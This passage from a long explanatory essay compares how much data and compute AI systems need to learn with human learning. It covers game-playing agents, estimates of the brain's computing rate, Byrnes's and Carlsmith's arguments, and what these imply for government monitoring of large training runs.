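Models that need less data may also need more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters. The best single model in the weight-decay experiments had 140 times as many, so it takes about 140 times as much compute to process each token. Running an ensemble means running every member, and the best version of the 256-pass q0 model combines 128 copies. Distillation can avoid much of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, and the single model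 kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

These results support the view that machines can learn from less data by using more compute. Byrnes expects an undiscovered learning method to need less of both. The results are weaker evidence against this prediction, because every method here still trains a neural network in roughly the usual way.

### Companies founded to solve the problem

Flapping Airplanes raised 180 million dollars to build models that learn from far less data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Its researchers are considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. That range is roughly the ratio of the amount of language models take in to the amount people do,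 and it doesn't measure how much either needs.

Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reported that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. A hundredfold saving would be about eight times the Slowrun record, but even with that saving, a model like DeepSeek's would read about 2,500 times as much as a child hears. Both companies' figures are estimates or goals that accompanied fundraising, not experimental results.

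David Cahn of Sequoia, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data, not compute, now limits AI and that developers have already run out of internet data. The published forecast has a median date of 2028 for running out. Cahn contrasts the large AI companies' preference for results within a year or two with research that may take five to ten years, and he expects Flapping Airplanes to make many bets, each of which will probably fail.

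## Game-playing agents limited to two hours of play

Unlike the fixed text a language model trains on, a game responds to what the player does. An agent can therefore learn a model of those responses and practise inside it, using extra compute to make up for limited experience. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on old video games, because they can limit an agent to about two hours of play and compare its score with a person's.

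### The Atari 100k test

Kaiser and colleagues proposed the standard test, Atari 100k, in 2020, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). It uses 26 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each game. At each step it chooses one action, which the console repeats for four frames. The total is 400,000 frames per game, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play at 60 frames a second.

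Games count points on very different scales, so researchers convert each score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent scores 0 if it does no better than pressing buttons at random and 1 if it matches the human tester. The testers had two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so they were not experts, and world records are far higher than their scores. The choice of games also helps the agents. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that none of the 26 games requires advanced exploration or memory.

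Earlier agents used far more experience. DQN, which popularized learning Atari games from the screen in 2015, played 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, and its median score was still slightly below the human score. AlphaZero played 21 million games against itself. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played itself for 13,300 years of game time to reach the Grandmaster league, while a person can become a competitive player in well under a year.

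Like the sizes of text corpora, these totals are poor evidence of the minimum a learner needs, because simulated games are cheap.

### How EfficientZero V2 learns

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the average human score on Atari 100k. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the agent and extended it to simulated robots.

The agent has four networks. The first turns the screen into a list of numbers that describes the situation. The second takes this list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the reward. These two form the world model. The third picks out promising actions, and the fourth estimates the agent's future reward from a given situation.

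Rewards alone are not enough to train a good world model, because most steps in many games bring no reward. EfficientZero also compares the predicted list with the list the first network produces from the next real screen, and adjusts the networks so that the two lists match more closely. Each step then provides hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of one.

Before each move in an Atari game, the agent samples up to eight actions and tests them in the world model, using a total of 16 imagined steps. It divides these steps among the candidates, drops the weaker half, and uses the remaining steps on the better ones. The search usually finds a better move than the action network would choose alone, so the agent trains that network to imitate the result.

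The agent also reanalyses its old play. The rewards in a stored game were earned by an earlier, weaker version of the agent, so they can badly underestimate what a good player would have achieved from the same position. The agent therefore searches again from that position with its current networks and learns from the new result. Early in training the world model is too inaccurate for this, so for the first 40,000 training steps the agent estimates future rewards from those it actually received. Throughout training, it does the same for its most recent play.

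### What two hours of play can achieve

EfficientZero V2 has a published mean score of 2.43 times the human score and a median of 1.29 times. The per-game scores in the same paper give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so the published averages are slightly off. The agent beats the human tester on 15 of the 26 games.

The mean is misleading. Breakout and Demon Attack, where the agent scores more than twelve times as well as the tester, account for about 40 percent of it. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, the agent gets 100 points and the tester gets 69,571, for a normalised score of 0.001. In Freeway, where the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road, the agent scores zero, although the first EfficientZero averaged 21.8 crossings.

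Planning helps little in games where rewards are minutes away, because sixteen imagined steps cover at most about one second of play. The agent has to rely on its estimate of future reward, which can't improve until the agent has found some rewards by luck.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (Kaiser and colleagues) | 2020 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
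| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| Ensemble agent with controlled value estimates | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster) has no world model to plan in. It uses a larger network than its predecessors, trains on each stored step many times and periodically resets part of the network to prevent overfitting. The agent in the last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 1.07, the highest among the agents it compares. The comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, whose per-game scores give an interquartile mean of about 1.3.

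Progress on this test seems to have slowed since 2024. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) claimed a record for world-model agents that don't search ahead, with a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) claimed a new best interquartile mean, using another world-model agent, Simulus, as its baseline. No agent described here has a higher mean or median than EfficientZero V2.

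Most of these agents also train a new network for each game, which is far from the generality AGI requires. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) used a single model for all 26 games and reached a mean score of 1.10.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

The Dreamer agents apply the same idea to a much harder game. In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond has to gather wood, make tools, use them to make better ones and dig in the right places. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds without human examples. Every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, or 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

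Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by hired players, including their mouse and keyboard actions (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It first learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward. Finally, it practised the tasks by reinforcement learning inside its own predicted video.

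In 1,000 Minecraft test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90 percent of the time and an iron one 29 percent of the time, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An earlier OpenAI agent learned to imitate 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used, and rarely got further than making sticks.

The 0.7 percent success rate is impressive for an agent that had never played the real game, but the agent is still far less data-efficient than people are. The recordings it learned from are as long as 318 eight-hour days, and few people would still fail to find diamonds after that much practice.

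The more encouraging result for data efficiency is that most of the video didn't need action labels. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, it predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 percent as well as a model trained with all the actions, depending on the measure. If this holds outside Minecraft, an agent could learn most of what it needs to know about the world from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and would need only a small amount of video with recorded actions.

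### The computing behind each real step

EfficientZero V2 needs less play because it computes more on each step. It makes one training update per real step, using 256 stored positions. If it searches again from each position, with 16 imagined steps per search, the update takes 256 × 16 = 4,096 imagined steps. Choosing the real move takes another 16. Over 100,000 real steps, the total is about 411 million imagined steps, which would take about 317 days of continuous play at the real game's speed.

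Training these agents still takes very little compute by the standards of language models, because the networks are small. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that on a single RTX 3090, a consumer gaming chip, DreamerV3 takes 4 to 4.5 hours per game to train, and DIAMOND, which generates detailed images of the screen, takes 145 to 150. At the chip's peak rate of about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, DIAMOND would use at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per game, roughly 500,000 times less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run.

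More compute doesn't reliably improve play. DIAMOND takes over 30 times as long as DreamerV3 and has a higher mean score (1.46 against 1.12) but a lower median. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested two ways of making BBF about five times larger. Using a single wider network took 14 times as much computing time and lowered the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.72. Averaging the estimates of five separate networks took 8 times as much and raised it to 0.96. This gain is modest, but it fits the experiments on text, where ensembles also used limited data better than one large model did.

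Search methods can also need very different amounts of compute to get similar results. On simulated robot tasks with direct readings of the robot's position, the agent TD-MPC2 averaged 741 points and predicted 9,216 states before each move, while EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 points and predicted 32. Learning from little data can therefore require far less compute than the first successful method uses.

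### Whether imagined games count as experience

Steven Byrnes objects to using these agents as evidence that machines can match human data efficiency. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated tens of millions more, he would find that interesting but would still consider the tens of millions an essential fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person also has to stop paying attention to the world to replay a memory or imagine a chess game, so in people such practice mostly replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

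EfficientZero V2 has about ten months of experience in each game if imagined steps are counted, compared with two hours for the human tester. Counting them seems right for judging whether the agent learns as the brain does, but it is wrong when real experience is scarce and compute is cheap, as in robotics. Byrnes accepts that the methods are useful there.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested to Byrnes that people rehearse unconsciously, much faster than real time, which would weaken the objection. Byrnes finds this implausible. If the commenter is right, the brain too needs less data because it does more computing on each experience, and a machine that learned the same way might need a lot of compute.

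### How much players already know

The comparison with the tester is also unfair to the agent because the tester, though new to the game, already knew what ladders, keys and monsters were. Dubey and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge in 2018 by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid ladders and platforms behind textures, made similar objects look different, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways.

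Most of these changes, made alone, slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked. In a smaller version of the game, hiding what objects were or what they were for made little difference to a curiosity-driven agent, because it started with no knowledge of either, but the agent slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

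Familiar cues therefore made people more than ten times faster in this game. The full benefit of prior knowledge may be larger, since even the slowest players still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something on the screen. But some of the changes could have misled people, which can slow them more than a missing cue would. The experiment also can't show whether people with no prior knowledge at all would learn as slowly as a blank network.

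In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues gave an agent some of this knowledge by programming in the assumptions that a game contains objects, physical rules, other agents and goals. The agent had to work out only how these behaved in each game. It learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do.

Byrnes replies that the agent was not a deep learning system, so its success is no evidence about deep learning. He is right that it doesn't show that a neural network could acquire or use the assumptions the agent started with. But it does show that a machine that starts with the right assumptions can learn these games at nearly human speed without copying the brain's learning method. This weakens the argument that fast human learning of video games must come from a method nobody has found.

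Pretraining may supply some of the same knowledge without anyone writing it by hand. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of several games and control tasks and had it write programs to play them. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less play, and some tasks needed no practice. However, the agent could read the rules in the source code, while an Atari 100k agent has to discover them from the screen. GPT-6 Astra also needed an enormous training run before it could write such programs with so little practice.

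### Learning to drive

The same questions apply to driving. A person learning to drive needs a few dozen hours of practice. Self-driving systems such as Waymo's and Tesla's have trained for years, and the data behind such systems run to billions of miles. Thirty hours at 30 miles an hour is 900 miles, so one billion miles is over a million times as much.

Childhood accounts for much of this ratio, but not all of it. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Even if all of them counted as driving practice, a billion miles, which would take 33 million hours at the same speed, would be about 360 times as much. The remaining gap may be due more to the companies' aims than to how well their systems learn. They want cars that crash less often than people do, which requires finding and handling very rare dangers, whereas new drivers crash more than experienced ones. The companies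 may also have collected far more miles than their systems needed.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with self-driving companies' data is unfair, and bases his argument on a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks someone would have used it already, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

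His critic on LessWrong attributes much of the difficulty to the car's onboard computer, which has to run the self-driving system and so limits the size of its model. The critic gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few conventional additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The enlarged model would need more than 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard computer has. The critic accepts that some ideas are still missing, especially for building world models that carry over to new situations, but he expects those ideas to require more compute too.

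Nobody has tested either prediction. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times a learner's practice but less than a fifth of the waking hours in a childhood. The critic is therefore predicting something close to human data efficiency, if childhood experience counts as training data. Companies have a good reason to keep their models small enough for the onboard computer, but that doesn't explain why no laboratory has demonstrated the learner Byrnes describes, because researchers could train one in a data centre and test it in a driving simulator. The cost of training such a large model might explain the lack of a demonstration, and so might the lack of a suitable method.

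## The brain's computing rate and the claim that one gaming GPU is enough

Byrnes has told his critic that his main reason for expecting AGI to need little compute is an estimate of the brain's computing rate, not the data gap. A newborn can become a working engineer in about twenty years. If we knew the brain's computing rate, we could multiply it by twenty years to get an amount of training compute that has already been enough for many people. But brains don't perform floating-point operations, so researchers have to ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does.

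### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) looked for a computing rate that would be enough to match the brain, though the minimum may be much lower. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. He compares the task to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. That many bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need fewer.

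His mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He gives this method the most weight.

The functional method takes the compute a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), shows that the results vary widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies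 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Moravec's figure leaves out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to different lighting, and the neural networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computing rate. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature gives off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The true figure is probably far lower, since the brain spends much of its energy moving signals along nerve fibres, which involves no calculation.

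The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. Carlsmith's very preliminary estimates using this method range from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Counting spikes through synapses

Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate counts how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and multiplies by the arithmetic needed to work out what each one does to the receiving cell:

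(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A simple model, in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage, needs about 1 FLOP per spike. The upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for complications.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough for models more detailed than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

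This leaves out most of the chemistry inside a cell. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can ignore the rest. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Chemical signals that spread slowly or imprecisely may matter to the brain, but they should add little to the compute needed.

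Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. A researcher who later spent several months on the question with different sources also arrived at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

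### How Byrnes gets to one graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes keeps Carlsmith's method but argues for lower inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the estimate of 10¹⁵ seems to give every neuron as many connections as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes a second is more accurate than 1. He also counts only 1 FLOP per spike, citing a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than detect whether certain inputs arrived together. These inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

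Byrnes treats even 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound, because simulating a machine's parts is a wasteful way to do what the machine does. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo games console almost perfectly, while 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could run the same games with small flaws. Byrnes suggests that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could need about 100 times less compute than simulating neurons would take, though he says he is giving this number without justification.

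The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when he was writing, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper bound. He gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

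Both probabilities are about running an AGI roughly three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. They are of little use for estimating what the first AGI would need. Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a lot of computing, and rely on brute force instead for years.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher figure. In January 2023 their median forecast was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI matching people, five years after the first demonstration of such an AI. Byrnes suspects that many of them assumed there would be no important new algorithms. The question's test was also easier than his, and he thinks a very large language model might pass it.

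It would take about twelve RTX 4090s to match Carlsmith's central estimate and about 1,200 to match the top of his range. If either figure is right, running one AGI would still use only a small part of a large data centre.

### Yudkowsky's claim about old home computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could threaten humanity, goes much further. He has said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

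Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims, and the one about the 286 looks wrong. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has 9 million pixels a second, and a typical 286 ran at about 10 million clock cycles a second, so it couldn't perform even a few operations on each pixel. It also couldn't address more than 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes doubts is enough to hold what a person knows.

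Better evidence supports the weaker idea that some hard tasks need much less computing than the human brain uses for them. A network with under 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows by how much. He thought it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow's, if designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people in those fields.

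### Memory and bandwidth

A graphics card also has to store the AGI's knowledge and retrieve it quickly. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

Byrnes estimated in 2023 that an adult brain holds about 10 gigabytes of information. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds 100 times as much information as a person does about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and similar topics. This implies that the tenth of the cortex that stores such information holds about 1 gigabyte, and that the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The gaming GPU can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

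Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much English text compresses to perhaps 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised things that are harder to compress, such as phone books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the card's memory, and the card could read it only ten times a second. Byrnes did not change his probabilities, because he had already allowed for being wrong and thinks that most of a person's memories are inactive at any moment.

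Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, thinks that memory would be the constraint and that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs. According to Byrnes, Cannell objects that compact storage requires extra computing, so an AGI that compressed a brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes would need many more FLOP/s to use it. Cannell also finds it implausible that a language model stores 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable.

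Byrnes replies that people are better at working things out, which needn't require more stored information. To test the point about compression, he compares GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, that tenth would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. He estimates that training GPT-3 on one token takes a tenth as much, so GPT-3, the compact model, seems to need less computing. The rule C = 6 × N × D gives about 10¹² FLOP per token, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Equating a token with a thought is also very rough, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either side.

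Another objection is that a GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse and most are silent at any moment. According to one reply to Byrnes's post, processing a dense grid containing all those connections would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and just fetching the numbers fast enough would take 100 cards. A computer engineer who gave every synapse one byte arrived at 960 data-centre cards, costing about $24 million.

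Byrnes answers that a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to copy its wiring. He believes existing networks for speech recognition, image recognition and robot control would each compress to under a gigabyte. This reply is reasonable for a finished system but weaker for training. Byrnes now thinks a learner needs much more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations until the evidence rules most of them out.

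### From running an AGI to training one

By age 20, a competent engineer has used about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of work takes. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running the system for a year, apparently by extrapolating from language models. If the human ratio applies to AGI, anyone who can afford to run one for a few decades can also afford to train one.

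The ratio for language models is so large because they train on so much text. A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that ran nonstop for a year at ten tokens a second would process 315 million tokens, each using about a third of the compute that a token takes in training. The model's training run used as much compute as running it this way for about 300,000 years. Karnofsky's ratio implies a system that learns from far more data than that.

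Some people explain the difference by saying that evolution made the brain too large for its lifespan. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a network with 100 trillion parameters should train on 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take about six million years at ten tokens a second. On this view, people are large models that stop training early. Byrnes thinks there is probably some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because he questions whether the brain's memory is that large and whether the Chinchilla law applies to it.

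The table multiplies several estimates of the brain's computing rate by twenty years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. It also shows how many years one RTX 4090 would take to do the same amount of computing at full speed.

| Assumed rate (FLOP/s) | Basis | Twenty-year total (FLOP) | Years on one RTX 4090 | Compared with GPT-6 Astra (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes, with his saving of 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.24 | 1.6 million times less |
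| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes, upper bound | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 | 16,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, central estimate | 6.3 × 10²³ | 240 | 1,600 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, top of mechanistic range | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 | 16 times less |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 240 million | 630 times more |

For every rate up to 10¹⁷, the total is smaller than the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If Carlsmith's mechanistic range is right, developers already have more than enough compute to train something like a brain and lack only the method. But the totals count only computation after birth, so they leave out whatever computation it took for that method to evolve.

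Training on a single gaming card depends on the factor of 100 that Byrnes did not justify. Without it, training would take 24 years. In 2025 he guessed that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, with GPT-4 as his reference point. That comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or eight years on one card. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten of these data-centre chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would need about three and a half weeks. Byrnes's figures therefore fit a small rack of rented chips better than a home computer, though many thousands of groups could afford either.

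### The case for an undiscovered method

Byrnes made his wider argument in 2025, when he defended a scenario often called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with few computers builds an AI that quickly becomes far more capable than people. He thinks language models will never become AGI, and that a different method needing much less compute will replace them.

His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. It starts out more or less random and learns vision, language and movement. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used that same design to invent farming, science and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

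Byrnes also points to the 2020 scaling experiments by Kaplan's team, in which performance improved with compute along different curves for transformers and an older type of network. A new kind of learner could follow yet another curve, and we could then infer little about AGI's compute needs from those of language models. The principle is sound, but the measured differences are far smaller than his argument requires. The growing network tested by Chen and colleagues cut compute by a factor of 1.8 at its largest scale, while Byrnes expects a factor of 1,000 or more.

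The cortex is good evidence that a better method exists, at least for learning from little data. It is weaker evidence that the method would need less compute, because that saving depends on the disputed rates in the table. It also doesn't show how long people will take to find the method.

### Objections and replies

A method that needs so little compute might exist without anyone having found it yet, even though companies spend billions of dollars on AI. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies. But people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and a million-dollar prize has not yet produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

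Cost may also have held researchers back. One reply to Byrnes's 2025 argument put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a rough figure for a human lifetime, at about 200,000 dollars, so few groups could have afforded many experiments on that scale before. This explanation fits Carlsmith's central estimate better than the lower figures Byrnes favours. If 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, a hobbyist with an RTX 4090 could have completed a training run in three months at any time since the card went on sale in 2022.

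Byrnes thinks early versions of this method would not be useful, so they wouldn't attract money or give people warning the way one might expect from a revolutionary method. Language models became useful quickly by imitating what people write, whereas a brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess. Most people would ignore it until it did something language models can't. He expects it to go from there to superhuman ability within about two years, with no more than about 30 person-years of research. These figures follow from his belief that the core method is simple, so they aren't evidence that it is.

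Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding its learning method. Byrnes agrees, and says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other. He still guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could take longer. Deep learning was a minor field as recently as 2012, and he expects the huge existing literature on the brain to supply the details once someone finds the main principle. The slow progress of neuroscience is a good reason to doubt his dates, but it isn't evidence of how much compute the method would need.

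Other critics think there is little left to discover because transformers already do much of what the cortex does. Several studies have found that activity inside language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas. Newer designs such as Mamba perform only about as well as transformers, which suggests to some people that most remaining gains will come from scale.

Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, but scientists know only about networks without shared filters. They would find similar features in similar layers of both and conclude that the brain used the kind of network they knew, missing the shared filters that let it learn from less data. He adds that the brain keeps learning throughout life and does not learn by the kind of imitation used to train language models. The equal performance of different designs could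 also mean that they share a limitation. His reply shows that the brain studies can't settle the question, but not that a better method would need little compute.

Neurons might also do more computing than Byrnes assumes. Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating one cortical neuron in detail took an artificial network of five to eight layers, and Carlsmith notes that this could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Byrnes answers that an accurate physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, even though only whether the transistor is on or off matters for computing.

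The researcher David Dalrymple raises a more specific objection about learning. He estimates 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, because synapses seem to change through complex processes that unfold over hundredths of a second. Processes too slow to affect a single thought can still affect what a person learns, so an estimate high enough for running an AGI could be too low for training one. Even so, his figure gives a twenty-year total below GPT-6 Astra's.

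### Whether saving data costs compute

Byrnes's critic on LessWrong argued in June 2026 that known methods can explain most of the human advantage in data efficiency, and that most of these methods use more compute. Practising inside a world model, rereading, writing new training text and using larger networks all increase the arithmetic per real example. People also inherit useful assumptions, which an AI developer would have to design or use compute to find. The critic accepts that the core of intelligence may be simple and that an AGI's training program might be only a few hundred lines long, but thinks training would need at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer card, and probably more than today's frontier systems use.

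A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/400 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The critic's minimum would therefore rule out training on a home computer but not in a modest data centre. There is less support for the stronger claim that AGI will need more compute than current training runs.

In the experiments on text and games, the largest data savings required much more compute, though a few smaller savings also reduced compute. But a survey of known methods can't rule out an unknown one that saves as much data without the extra compute, and Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain's computing rate instead.

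Their disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether the brain learns from little data by using a lot of compute. If each synapse does about 1 FLOP of useful work per spike, a person learns with much less compute than a frontier model, so a low-compute method exists. If the brain is a vast network that does a lot of hidden computing on each experience, its data efficiency may require as much compute as the critic thinks.

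### What this means for monitoring large data centres

If Byrnes is right, a government that requires developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and watches the data centres large enough for them, could miss an AGI trained in a run hundreds of times smaller. He expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide to be able to train an AGI, and thinks knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only marginally. A 20-year run at Carlsmith's central rate would also fall below the reporting threshold, though one at the top of his mechanistic range would exceed it.

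Lowering the limit would help only up to a point. Regulators could perhaps track clusters of a thousand cards, but they could hardly track every cluster of ten. Byrnes thinks the research that matters consists of small, openly published experiments, and he sees almost no chance of governments controlling it. One commenter on his post argued that limits on compute could even make AGI arrive sooner by pushing companies to seek more efficient methods.

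The critic concludes the opposite, that more efficient methods are unlikely to make controls on training compute irrelevant. If AGI needs more compute than today's largest training runs, a few companies will train the first AGI systems in data centers that governments can find. The critic is much less confident about controlling finished systems, since a trained model can take far less compute to run than to train and might fit on a consumer graphics card.

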